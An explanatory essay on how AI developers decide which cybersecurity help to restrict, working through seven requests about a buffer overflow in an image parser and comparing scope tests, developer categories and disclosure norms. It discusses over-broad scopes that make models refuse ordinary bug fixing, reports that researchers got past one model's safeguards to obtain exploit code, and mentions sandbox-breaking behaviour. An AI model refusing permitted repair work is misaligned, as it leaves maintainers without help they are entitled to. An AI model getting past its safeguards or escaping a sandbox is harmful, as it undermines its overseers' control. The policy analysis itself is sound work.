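# Separating ordinary bug fixing from restricted cyber assistance in AI models

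## Why fixing bugs involves finding vulnerabilities

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it, and the strongest can turn those flaws into attacks. Developers therefore limit the cybersecurity help their models give the public. The cyber tasks that a developer wants its safeguards to block or limit make up a *restricted domain*, and the written definition of that domain is its *scope*. A scope is hard to write because much security work is *dual-use*, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. Someone repairing a flaw and someone exploiting it both have to learn where it is and what triggers it.

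### A crash in an image parser

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small open-source image parser, which reads picture files and passes the pixels to other programs. A user reports a crash and attaches the picture that caused it. The maintainer traces the crash to a few lines of C. The parser reads the picture's dimensions from the top of the file, sets aside a block of memory of that size (a *buffer*) and copies the pixels in. This file contains more pixel data than its dimensions call for, and the parser doesn't check for that, so it copies past the end of the buffer into memory that holds other data.

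So far the maintainer has a *bug*, a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its programmers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. This one may also be a *vulnerability*, because whoever made the picture chose the bytes that landed outside the buffer. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow. Whether this bug is one depends on things the maintainer does not know yet, such as whether pictures from strangers ever reach this code.

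Buffer overflows in CGIF, a tool that processes GIF files, are an ordinary example. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found them, along with other previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The user's picture, reduced to the bytes needed to crash the program, is a *proof of concept*, the smallest input or code that shows a vulnerability is real. A proof of concept may fall well short of an *exploit*, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access, control or data. The picture crashes the program but doesn't give anyone control of the machine.

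The maintainer then writes a *patch*, a code change that removes a vulnerability or other bug. Here the patch adds one comparison before the copying starts. If the flaw counts as a vulnerability, it can also get a *CVE* record, an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that everyone who discusses it uses the same number. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding vulnerabilities.

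Before the patch exists, the overflow is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability with no fix. Once the maintainer releases the patch, it becomes an *n-day*, a vulnerability with a fix that not everyone has installed. Users without the patch are still exposed, and because the parser is open source, anyone can compare the code before and after the patch to see which check was missing. According to Contrast Security's glossary entry on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's attack-testing team reported that the model could develop n-day exploits starting from a public CVE number and the identifier of a code change.

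Zero-days can go unpatched for a long time. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Flaws have become easy to find, but maintainers' time to understand and repair them is scarce. A safeguard that hinders repair therefore does harm that it might not have done a few years ago.

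### Seven requests

The maintainer, or someone else who has the same picture and the same source code, could ask a model for any of these:

- (a) explain the crash;
- (b) find the cause and fix it;
- (c) write a regression test that triggers it, meaning an automatic check that feeds the bad picture to the parser after every later change, so that the bug cannot quietly return;
- (d) search the codebase for the same mistake;
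- (e) judge whether an attacker could control memory through it;
- (f) write code that takes control of the program;
- (g) find exposed systems running the old version.

Requests (a) and (b) are maintenance, because the person asking already has the crash and the result is a safer parser. Both still involve finding a vulnerability, since fixing the overflow requires locating the exact line that causes it. A rule against "finding vulnerabilities", read literally, would forbid both.

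Request (g) is attack preparation. Repairing the parser doesn't require a list of other people's machines, though a company does need to know which of its own computers run the old version.

People disagree about the four requests in between. In (c), the regression test contains a file that triggers the overflow, so a good regression test is nearly the same thing as a proof of concept. This is tolerable because triggering a flaw falls well short of using it in an attack. Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 environments built around real CVEs, and found that every language model could reach or trigger the vulnerabilities, but only some got further. If every model can do this, then a new model provides little *uplift* for this request, meaning that it lets an attacker do little beyond what other available models and tools already allow.

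The output of (d) is new. Programmers repeat their mistakes, so a maintainer who has found one unchecked copy is right to look for others. Claude did this on GhostScript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. According to AI Productivity's summary of Anthropic's account, the model read the project's history of fixes and then found places where the same error was still unpatched. A maintainer who gets that list writes more patches, while someone who keeps it quiet has a set of zero-days, and both may have worded the request identically.

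Maintainers need (e) because they get more warnings than they have time to check. Tools that scan code for suspicious patterns raise many false alarms, and checking whether an attacker could reach the flaw helps filter them out. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source bug-finding system that works this way. It first discards code that no outside input can reach, which cut the 15,232 functions of the encryption library OpenSSL to 390. A model then separates vulnerable code that outsiders can reach from unsafe code that they cannot, leaving 49 units for closer review. Later, a model plays a remote attacker with limited powers, tries several routes against each unit and records what stopped it.

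People and models both get this judgement wrong. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high, because severity depends on how people deploy the software, which is hard to tell from source code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, declined to treat 19 of 34 published AI reports as vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). A model that does (e) well would prevent a lot of wasted work, but its answer would also be a reasonable first draft of an attack plan.

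Defensive tools do something close to (f), which makes it hard to group with (g). In the last stage of Korda and Evron's OpenAnt, a model writes a script that tries to reproduce the exploit, runs it inside a sealed container with a two-minute limit, and deletes everything afterwards, so that maintainers aren't bothered with flaws that turn out to be harmless. The image parser's maintainer doesn't need this step, though. The missing check belongs in the code whether or not anyone could have used the gap to take control, and an image that crashes the unpatched parser is enough to show that the patch works. The need for (f) arises mostly when someone has to be convinced, or when there are hundreds of findings and only enough time to address ten.

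Models differ much more on (f) than on (c). Anthropic took 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and gave each model five attempts at each one. Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview turned a known crash into a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials. That is a 72% success rate at a job that used to take a specialist. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* described the result as 181 usable attacks, which makes it sound larger than it is because the trials were repeated attempts at the same 50 vulnerabilities.

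### Why developers restrict anything

With this much overlap, a developer could decide to allow everything so that defenders benefit. The argument against doing so is based on what models can now do without a skilled person guiding them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises of a kind no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Harder ranges followed. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company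 network when nobody has planted one.

Two OpenAI models found one almost at once. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The details are in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
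|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the tests, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right setting for deciding whether safeguards are necessary, but it means the figures do not describe what a member of the public could get from the models.

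The result should be discounted somewhat, because nobody was defending the network while the models worked and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. An earlier outside evaluation was also less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model averaged a perfect score on smaller tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. How these models would do against an active security team is still unknown. Even so, a break-in that costs about as much as a hotel room is a strong reason to have some kind of restricted domain. Under OpenAI's own framework, a model can reach the Critical level by developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI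 considers its own results consistent with the rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy is mostly evidence about (f) and what follows it. A rediscovery test is better evidence about plain finding. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a small one. The blogger took nine vulnerabilities that Mythos had found and checked whether other models could spot them, without a hint, in the code from before each fix. Anthropic's version, CVE Rediscovery, covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 89.6% of them, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Scores on published flaws need some care because a model may have seen them in training. Korda and Evron stress this risk, and the blogger tried to avoid it by choosing only recent bugs.

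A model at that level would very probably find the overflow in the image parser, regardless of who asked. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on the same test with its safeguards disabled, so the eight-point gain is real but modest. The improvement between generations looks much larger for taking control of systems than for finding flaws, and a scope that treats the two alike is hard to justify on these numbers.

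Some people doubt that there is any danger. *I've done some things* suggests that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because it cost so much to run. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's findings and knew of real attacks using only two of them. This suggests that most vulnerabilities never lead to attacks. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if attackers had the same model, because Anthropic reports its findings privately to the people who can fix them, and at first it gave only about 50 organisations access to the model.

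Anthropic now offers one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards include *safety classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flag restricted tasks. Pogorelec reported that they block exploit generation and penetration testing, which means attacking a system to test its defences. Request (f) clearly falls within that scope.

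### Too wide and too narrow

An *over-inclusive* scope restricts legitimate work that would give attackers little help. For example, if a developer restricted every task that involves a memory error, the rule would cover (a) and (b), because the maintainer's overflow is a memory error. The parser would then stay broken while the picture that crashes it remained available in a public bug report. A scope is *under-inclusive* if it leaves out tasks that give attackers real help. A rule against attacks on named targets would restrict (g) when the request names a company, but it would allow (f), because exploit code for a library doesn't name a victim.

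A rule that blocks ordinary bug fixing or allows help with an attack is badly defined, and a classifier that applied it perfectly would still have the same fault. This problem is separate from the safety margin that developers sometimes add on purpose when they build the classifier. One rule can also have both faults. If a developer restricts any request that mentions an overflow or an exploit, the model will refuse to help a maintainer who pastes in a crash report that mentions an overflow, but it will list public servers that still run last month's version of an image library for anyone who asks.

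## Choosing the test for what is restricted

Setting the scope of the safeguards requires a test for whether they apply to a given request. The test could be based on the request's topic, the user's stated intent, the user's authorisation, the stage of an attack that the task belongs to, the technical content of the answer, or uplift. For each of the seven requests about the image parser, at least two of these tests give different results.

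### Topic, stated intent and authorisation

A topic test restricts anything about hacking. A small, fast classifier can apply it, and few attacks would get past it, since it is hard to ask for exploit code without mentioning security. But it also restricts the maintainer's crash report. OpenAI uses topic only as a first filter. In the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, one model picked out messages related to cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which classified each one by type of task. A topic test suits that first step because flagging an innocent message there uses only some computing time.

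A test based on stated intent can fail badly, even though it seems better at separating people who want to repair the parser from people who want to attack its users. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier language models two requests for identical actions. Both asked the model to use cloud credentials to find every stored file with a name like "password", download the files, then erase the past day's audit logs. Only the preamble differed. All three models refused the request with an openly malicious preamble and complied with the other.

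This is a single pair of prompts given to unnamed models, so it doesn't establish a failure rate. The failure is still serious, because a thief can leave out the preamble. The mistake was complying with one prompt, not refusing the other, since few honest administrators need to collect every password file and then destroy the record of doing so.

Stated intent is still useful as a reason to refuse, as when a user announces a plan to rob someone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals wider access, bans requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access. But a user's claim to be a defender is almost no evidence of good intent, since anyone can type it.

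Security professionals rely on authorisation. A penetration test and a break-in can consist of the same commands, and the difference is whether the system's owner agreed to them. This is the right distinction for work on somebody's network, but a model can't verify that the owner agreed. If it takes the user's word for it, it is relying on stated intent again.

Developers therefore check the account instead of the prompt. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example that uses a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused by default to write a working proof of concept, but wrote it for a verified defender. When the defender asked to run it against a live web address, GPT-5.5 refused, while a more permissive version for specialised partners complied. Neither prompt contained any evidence of permission.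 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a stricter boundary for accounts that the company considers higher risk.

Another serious weakness of the authorisation test is that anyone may download open-source software, such as the image parser, and attack their own copy. A criminal who develops an exploit on their own laptop is fully authorised until they use it on someone else. So the test separates (g), the search for exposed systems, from everything else on the list, but it doesn't distinguish a maintainer from an attacker on (d) or (f).

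### The stage of an attack

Security teams often describe an attack as a series of stages, as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain does. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue sorts hundreds of techniques by purpose, such as reconnaissance (learning about a target) or persistence (keeping access after a restart). A scope can restrict whatever matches a stage. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed the cyber classifier that launched with Claude Fable 5 to block reconnaissance, discovery and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to the next) as well as exploit development. Restricting by stage covers the large part of an attack that involves no exploit. It also gives the safeguards several chances to stop an AI agent that is carrying out an entire attack.

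The weakness of sorting tasks by stage is that tasks at the same stage can differ in how harmful and how ordinary they are. Linder and colleagues compared two nearly identical requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one for Windows computers and the other for Cisco Meraki network devices. ATT&CK, the Kill Chain and a third stage model all put both requests in the same class, but the experts who rated them judged the Windows request low in risk, within reach of a beginner and quite common among legitimate users. That seems right, since ordinary office software starts at login. They judged the Cisco request medium in risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

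Ranking the parser requests by attack stage also produces an odd order. Reconnaissance comes first in an attack, before much harm has happened, so a rule that grew stricter with each stage would restrict (g) least.

### Technical content: the five dimensions

Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by what a full and correct answer would do, whatever the user says about it. They rate each request on five dimensions.

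| Dimension | What it measures | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack's total work the model would do | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm, assuming the user is hostile | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The security expertise that the answer demonstrates | Technical non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
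| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Their clearest illustration is one request that grows. Each version starts by asking the model to scan a private Python codebase:

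- for syntax errors and unused imports, which contributes nothing to an attack;
- for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common web application flaws, which is a minimal contribution, since an attacker would learn where to look but would get no exploit;
- for the same flaws, and to write an exploit for any it finds, which is a meaningful contribution;
- for the same flaws, to write the exploits, then to find targets with Shodan (a search engine for devices connected to the internet) and run the exploits against them, which is near-full automation.

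Scanning for flaws, the step a crude rule would forbid, stays near the bottom of the scale and is close to (d), the maintainer's search for more unchecked copies. In another of their examples, the user asks for a similar scan and fixes for whatever it finds, which they rate as quite common among legitimate users. The third version corresponds to (f). The last combines (f) and (g) and adds the attack itself.

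On the offensive side, a developer wants to know how much an answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and how much damage the attack would do. The developer can estimate the first from contribution and complexity together, because help with a hard step is more useful to an attacker than help with an easy one. The estimate of damage comes from Offensive Risk, which covers how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how soon someone would notice. If one answer could serve several different attacks, the developer can average over them or use the worst case.

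The defensive value of allowing a request is roughly its benefit multiplied by how often honest people make it. Complexity also matters for defense, because expert-level help lets less experienced defenders do things they otherwise couldn't. A rule that refused requests because they were difficult would therefore hurt defenders as well as attackers.

Linder and colleagues deliberately measure harm and benefit differently. They assess harm one answer at a time, because a small number of capable attackers cause most of it, and they add up benefit over all users. The two measures have no common unit, so the five ratings can't be combined into one number that settles whether to refuse. A developer still has to decide how much risk a given amount of defensive value justifies.

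Specialists in cybersecurity and AI safety developed the dimensions through repeated argument. They first wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and labelled them on a trial set of dimensions, ignoring stated intent. They then looked for counterexamples, meaning pairs of prompts with identical labels that a reasonable policy might still treat differently. For each one, they sharpened a definition or added a dimension. They also dropped dimensions that did not separate any prompts, and stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples.

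That procedure is good evidence that the five dimensions capture most of what experts care about, but much weaker evidence that two people would label the same request the same way. Linder and colleagues found only minor disagreement about contribution, but they call the frequency labels highly subjective and recommend replacing them with usage data. Their annotators also disagreed about whether extracting passwords from a Windows domain's database requires the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner.

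To turn ratings into decisions, they sketch three example policies without recommending any. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, and they expect it to block a lot of useful defensive work. The other two use all five dimensions, and a single rating can change the outcome. For example, a request might have a meaningful contribution, medium risk, expert complexity and quite common legitimate use. Both policies allow it if its defensive benefit is significant, but the stricter of the two blocks it if the benefit is only moderate.

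The framework still has two gaps. It assesses one prompt at a time, so it can miss an attacker who splits a job into small requests. It also gives the same labels to writing an exploit and running one, though a developer may well want to allow the first and forbid the second. Linder and colleagues list that distinction as a possible sixth dimension.

### Uplift

An uplift test leaves alone whatever an attacker could get elsewhere, because restricting it would achieve little.

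Anthropic relied on this argument in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Under a test of topic or stage, this was a clear breach. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration, so getting past the safeguards had provided almost no uplift.

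Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion, because the Amazon report had led the US government to restrict the model. The comparison is still the right one, and naming the other models lets outsiders repeat it if they can get the report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, and accepted that it would flag more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic evidently didn't think low uplift alone made the behaviour acceptable.

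The test's baseline changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library that became public in December 2021. If a model had found it that month, when by assumption no other tool could, an attacker would have gained a lot. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker would gain nothing, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

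A scope based on uplift therefore goes out of date even when its wording stays the same. It also depends on what competitors do. If one developer releases a permissive model, every other developer's model provides less uplift, and a scope based on uplift alone would loosen across the industry without anyone having judged that to be safe. In practice, uplift also isn't visible in the request, because nobody knows whether other models could find a vulnerability until someone has found it.

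Linder and colleagues mention a user-specific version of uplift, the gap between what a particular user can already do and what the answer provides. This measure would be more informative, since an expert and a novice gain different things from the same exploit. But a user's skill is rarely clear from a single prompt.

### Where the tests disagree

The scores below assume an unverified user who gives no reason for the request and works on a downloaded copy of the parser. In (g), the exposed systems belong to other people. The content column follows the stricter of Linder and colleagues' two policies that use all five dimensions. Their experts did not rate these seven requests, so those scores are estimates.

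| Request | Topic | Stated intent | Authorisation | Stage | Content | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Explain the crash | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (b) Find the cause and fix it | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (c) Write a regression test that triggers it | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (d) Search for the same mistake elsewhere | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Unclear | Allow | Depends on the flaw |
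| (e) Judge whether an attacker could control memory | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Unclear | Allow | Unclear |
| (f) Write code that takes control | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| (g) Find exposed systems | Depends on wording | Allow | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Allow |

Topic and stated intent are nearly useless as the main test because each gives nearly the same answer for every case. A test based on topic can also miss (g) if the request doesn't mention security.

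Lower in the table, the authorisation test allows (f) because the user is attacking a private copy, while the stage, content and uplift tests all restrict it. The uplift test allows (g) because Shodan can already produce the list, while the tests that consider the list's purpose restrict it. The content and uplift tests diverge on (d) as models improve, because the request stays the same but a stronger model may find flaws that nobody else could have found.

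Content is the best starting point of the six tests. A developer can apply it to the request and the answer without knowing anything about the user, and it is the only test that takes the defender's loss into account. The developer also needs two of the other tests. Uplift is needed to decide how far (d) may go, because that depends on how capable the model is. Authorisation is the only way to give a professional tester (f) without giving it to everyone. Stated intent is worth keeping only as a reason to refuse.

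### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, Anthropic published the categories behind Fable 5's cyber classifiers. The lists are long. These are the entries nearest to the maintainer's work:

| Category | Intended treatment | Entries closest to maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block | Modifying or debugging malware; compromising a software supply chain |
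| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users | Exploit development, including memory-corruption work; bug bounties; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find; scanning publicly accessible systems |
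| Benign use | Allow | Debugging; secure coding; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities; managing patches; questions about historical vulnerabilities |

Anthropic justifies the prohibited category by arguing that ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for hiding from security software help attackers far more than defenders, so blocking them does defenders little harm. In Linder and colleagues' terms, these uses have high offensive risk and low defensive benefit.

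Anthropic admits that the argument doesn't cover the whole list. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network to check that their alarms work. Anthropic prohibits both anyway, arguing that they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Severity can therefore outweigh a real defensive use. Anthropic gives no figures for the harm or the defensive benefit, so an outsider can dispute where an item belongs but can't check the reasoning behind it.

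The high-risk category rests on the authorisation test. Penetration testers routinely develop exploits, and Anthropic accepts that only who is doing the work, and under what authority, separates it from a crime. Fable 5 couldn't apply this test, so the classifiers block these requests from everyone. Vulnerability finding falls into the high-risk or the low-risk category according to uplift. Anthropic has in effect used different tests for different tasks, which fits the pattern of disagreement among the tests better than any single rule would.

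A maintainer is likely to have problems with requests near the boundary between categories. Request (b) counts as benign because the user's crash report has already identified the overflow. But suppose the maintainer pastes in the same file and asks the model to fix anything that looks wrong. The model now has to find the flaws before it can fix them. If they are simple, the work is still benign. If one is subtle and other models would have missed it, the same request becomes high-uplift vulnerability finding, which neither the user nor the classifier could have known before the model answered.

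The benign category covers flaws that are "simple or already identified", so it leaves out the subtle, unnoticed flaws whose repair would help the parser's users most. Anthropic excludes them because they are also the most valuable to attackers. Both points are true, and the wording doesn't resolve the conflict between them. It leaves the hard cases to be judged by uplift. Anthropic has kept much the same line since. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, users need no verification to review code or patch "known issues".

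Some of the maintainer's other requests don't clearly fit any category. Anthropic's lists mention neither regression tests nor proofs of concept, so (c) could count as debugging or as the start of exploit development. The lists put all bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, in the high-risk category, even though much bounty work is the kind of flaw-finding that the low-risk category covers. A researcher who mentions the bounty may therefore get less help than one who doesn't, which makes stated intent part of the test again.

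The treatment of (g) is the most surprising. Scanning and listing publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk dual use, one step from benign, although for this parser such a list would mainly help an attacker. The reason is that the model provides little uplift, since Shodan can already find such systems. But that justifies the placement only if Anthropic reliably blocks (f), because the list is far more dangerous in the hands of someone who already has a working exploit.

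### Categories from other developers

OpenAI's taxonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex has three levels. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that someone could plausibly misuse. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning and "agentic vulnerability research", in which the model searches for flaws largely on its own. Harmful actions cover anything that enables unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

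This approach relies on scale and autonomy where Anthropic's list relies on uplift. The difference matters for (d). A maintainer who searches one small parser for one kind of mistake is clearly doing something smaller than a person who has an agent search a thousand projects on its own, even if both find flaws that any model could find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps this approach and reserves "scaled agentic vulnerability research" and chained exploit development for users with trusted access. Scale is easier to observe than uplift because it is visible in the account's activity. But a test based on scale can miss a single well-chosen zero-day, which can do more damage than a thousand trivial ones.

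The two companies also classify some of the same work differently. Anthropic counts taking malware apart to see how it works as benign. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI listed it alongside penetration testing among the uses its trusted access programme supports. Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. OpenAI concedes that experts who share a taxonomy still label edge cases differently, and that training the experts reduces these differences but does not eliminate them.

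Google's published rules are harder to compare. Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* applies to one product, AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms by repeatedly rewriting code. The document forbids scripts that automatically exploit vulnerabilities, which matches the other developers' treatment of (f). It also forbids any attempt to exploit cryptographic protocols, whereas Anthropic treats research tests of SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, as low-risk dual use. Google evidently doesn't apply one boundary to all its customers, since Google Cloud lists a model called "Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive)" and reserves the right to have people review prompts that its abuse classifiers flag.

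In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, discusses when a whole model needs stronger safeguards and which safeguards are enough. The Forum holds that firms must weigh the benefits to defenders, which is the principle behind Linder and colleagues' framework. But a principle for judging whole models doesn't determine which of the maintainer's seven requests should be restricted.

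Anthropic and OpenAI agree on (a) and (b), since both intend their public models to debug and patch, but they are harder to compare on (c). According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. In OpenAI's own tests, it completed 2.4% of such requests by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the company's access level for verified defenders. A maintainer who asks Astra for a picture that crashes the old parser will probably get it if the model treats the request as one for a regression test, but probably won't if it treats the same file as a proof-of-concept exploit.

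## What disclosure norms and export control already settle

People shared files that crash programs long before AI models could make them. They had to agree on who should get such a file and when to tell the public about the flaw behind it, and over time these habits became written rules. Governments later tried to control the export of some of the same material, and had to fix mistakes in their first rules. A developer defining which assistance to restrict can borrow from both, although many of the rules depend on facts that aren't available to a model.

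### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose that a security researcher found the overflow in the image parser. The usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Two international standards cover the maintainers' side. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with outsiders: how to receive a report and what to put in a public advisory. ISO/IEC 30111 deals with the work in between, from checking the report to releasing a fix. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, follows the whole process. For the parser it would go roughly like this:

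1. The researcher finds the overflow and makes a picture that triggers it.
2. The researcher sends the maintainer a private report with the picture attached. If nobody answers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can try to reach someone.
3. The maintainer opens the picture, sees the crash and decides how urgent it is.
4. The maintainer writes a patch and checks that the picture no longer crashes the parser.
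5. The maintainer releases the patch with an advisory that lists the affected versions, often under a CVE number.
6. Everyone who ships or runs the parser installs the new version.

The proof of concept plays a part in each of the first four steps. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a "reproducer" in every report, on the grounds that a flaw nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable, so it isn't a security bug. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, also asks for one, because the project turns it into a test case for the fix. If the reporter leaves it out, the maintainers have to write it themselves.

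This largely settles request (c), the regression test. A model that won't write the picture that triggers the crash is withholding a required part of an ordinary bug report. The kernel developers also welcome working exploits, which is closer to (f), but they promise not to release them without the reporter's consent. Their rule limits who gets the exploit, whereas the AI developers' default scopes restrict writing it at all.

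### How long a flaw stays secret

Those six steps don't stop a maintainer from ignoring the report, so finders set deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center's default is 45 days. The best-known deadline, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021, if a vendor released a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero kept the details private for another 30 days while users installed it.

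In July 2025 Project Zero said that, within about a week of each report, it would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline, but would publish no technical details or proof-of-concept code (Willis, 2025). The notice was for companies that build other people's code into their own products, since a fix doesn't protect their users until those companies ship it. The notice relies on the fact that an attacker gains much less from knowing that a product has a flaw than from knowing how to trigger it. But that gap is narrowing. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

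Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, three days apart.

| Policy | Time before publication | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | None |
| Anthropic, for reports sent before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days before full technical details |
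| Anthropic, for reports sent from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | 30 days before full technical details |
| OpenAI | No fixed time; usually waits for the maintainer's consent | No fixed time |

Both organisations argue that undisclosed vulnerabilities no longer stay secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders now rediscover the same vulnerability more often, though it gives no rate. In the kernel security team's experience, when researchers use AI to find bugs, several find the same bug at once, often on the same day.

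In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) dropped the 30-day wait between a patch and disclosure because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so waiting only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the fix. Anthropic also sets its disclosure deadlines by severity. Silvanovich rejects this because severity affects how much harm a flaw does, but not how likely an attacker is to find it. Silvanovich seems right about the odds of discovery, but deadlines also help maintainers decide what to fix first, and severity is a sensible guide to that.

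OpenAI started from a similar expectation and reached the opposite policy. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it predicted that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, and concluded that maintainers might need more time. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it can still publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maintainer is unreachable or isn't making a proper effort. An open-ended wait is kinder to a volunteer maintainer and may be the better rule for a flaw that is hard to find. But for a flaw that many models can spot, such as an unchecked copy in an image parser, it mostly helps whoever finds the flaw second.

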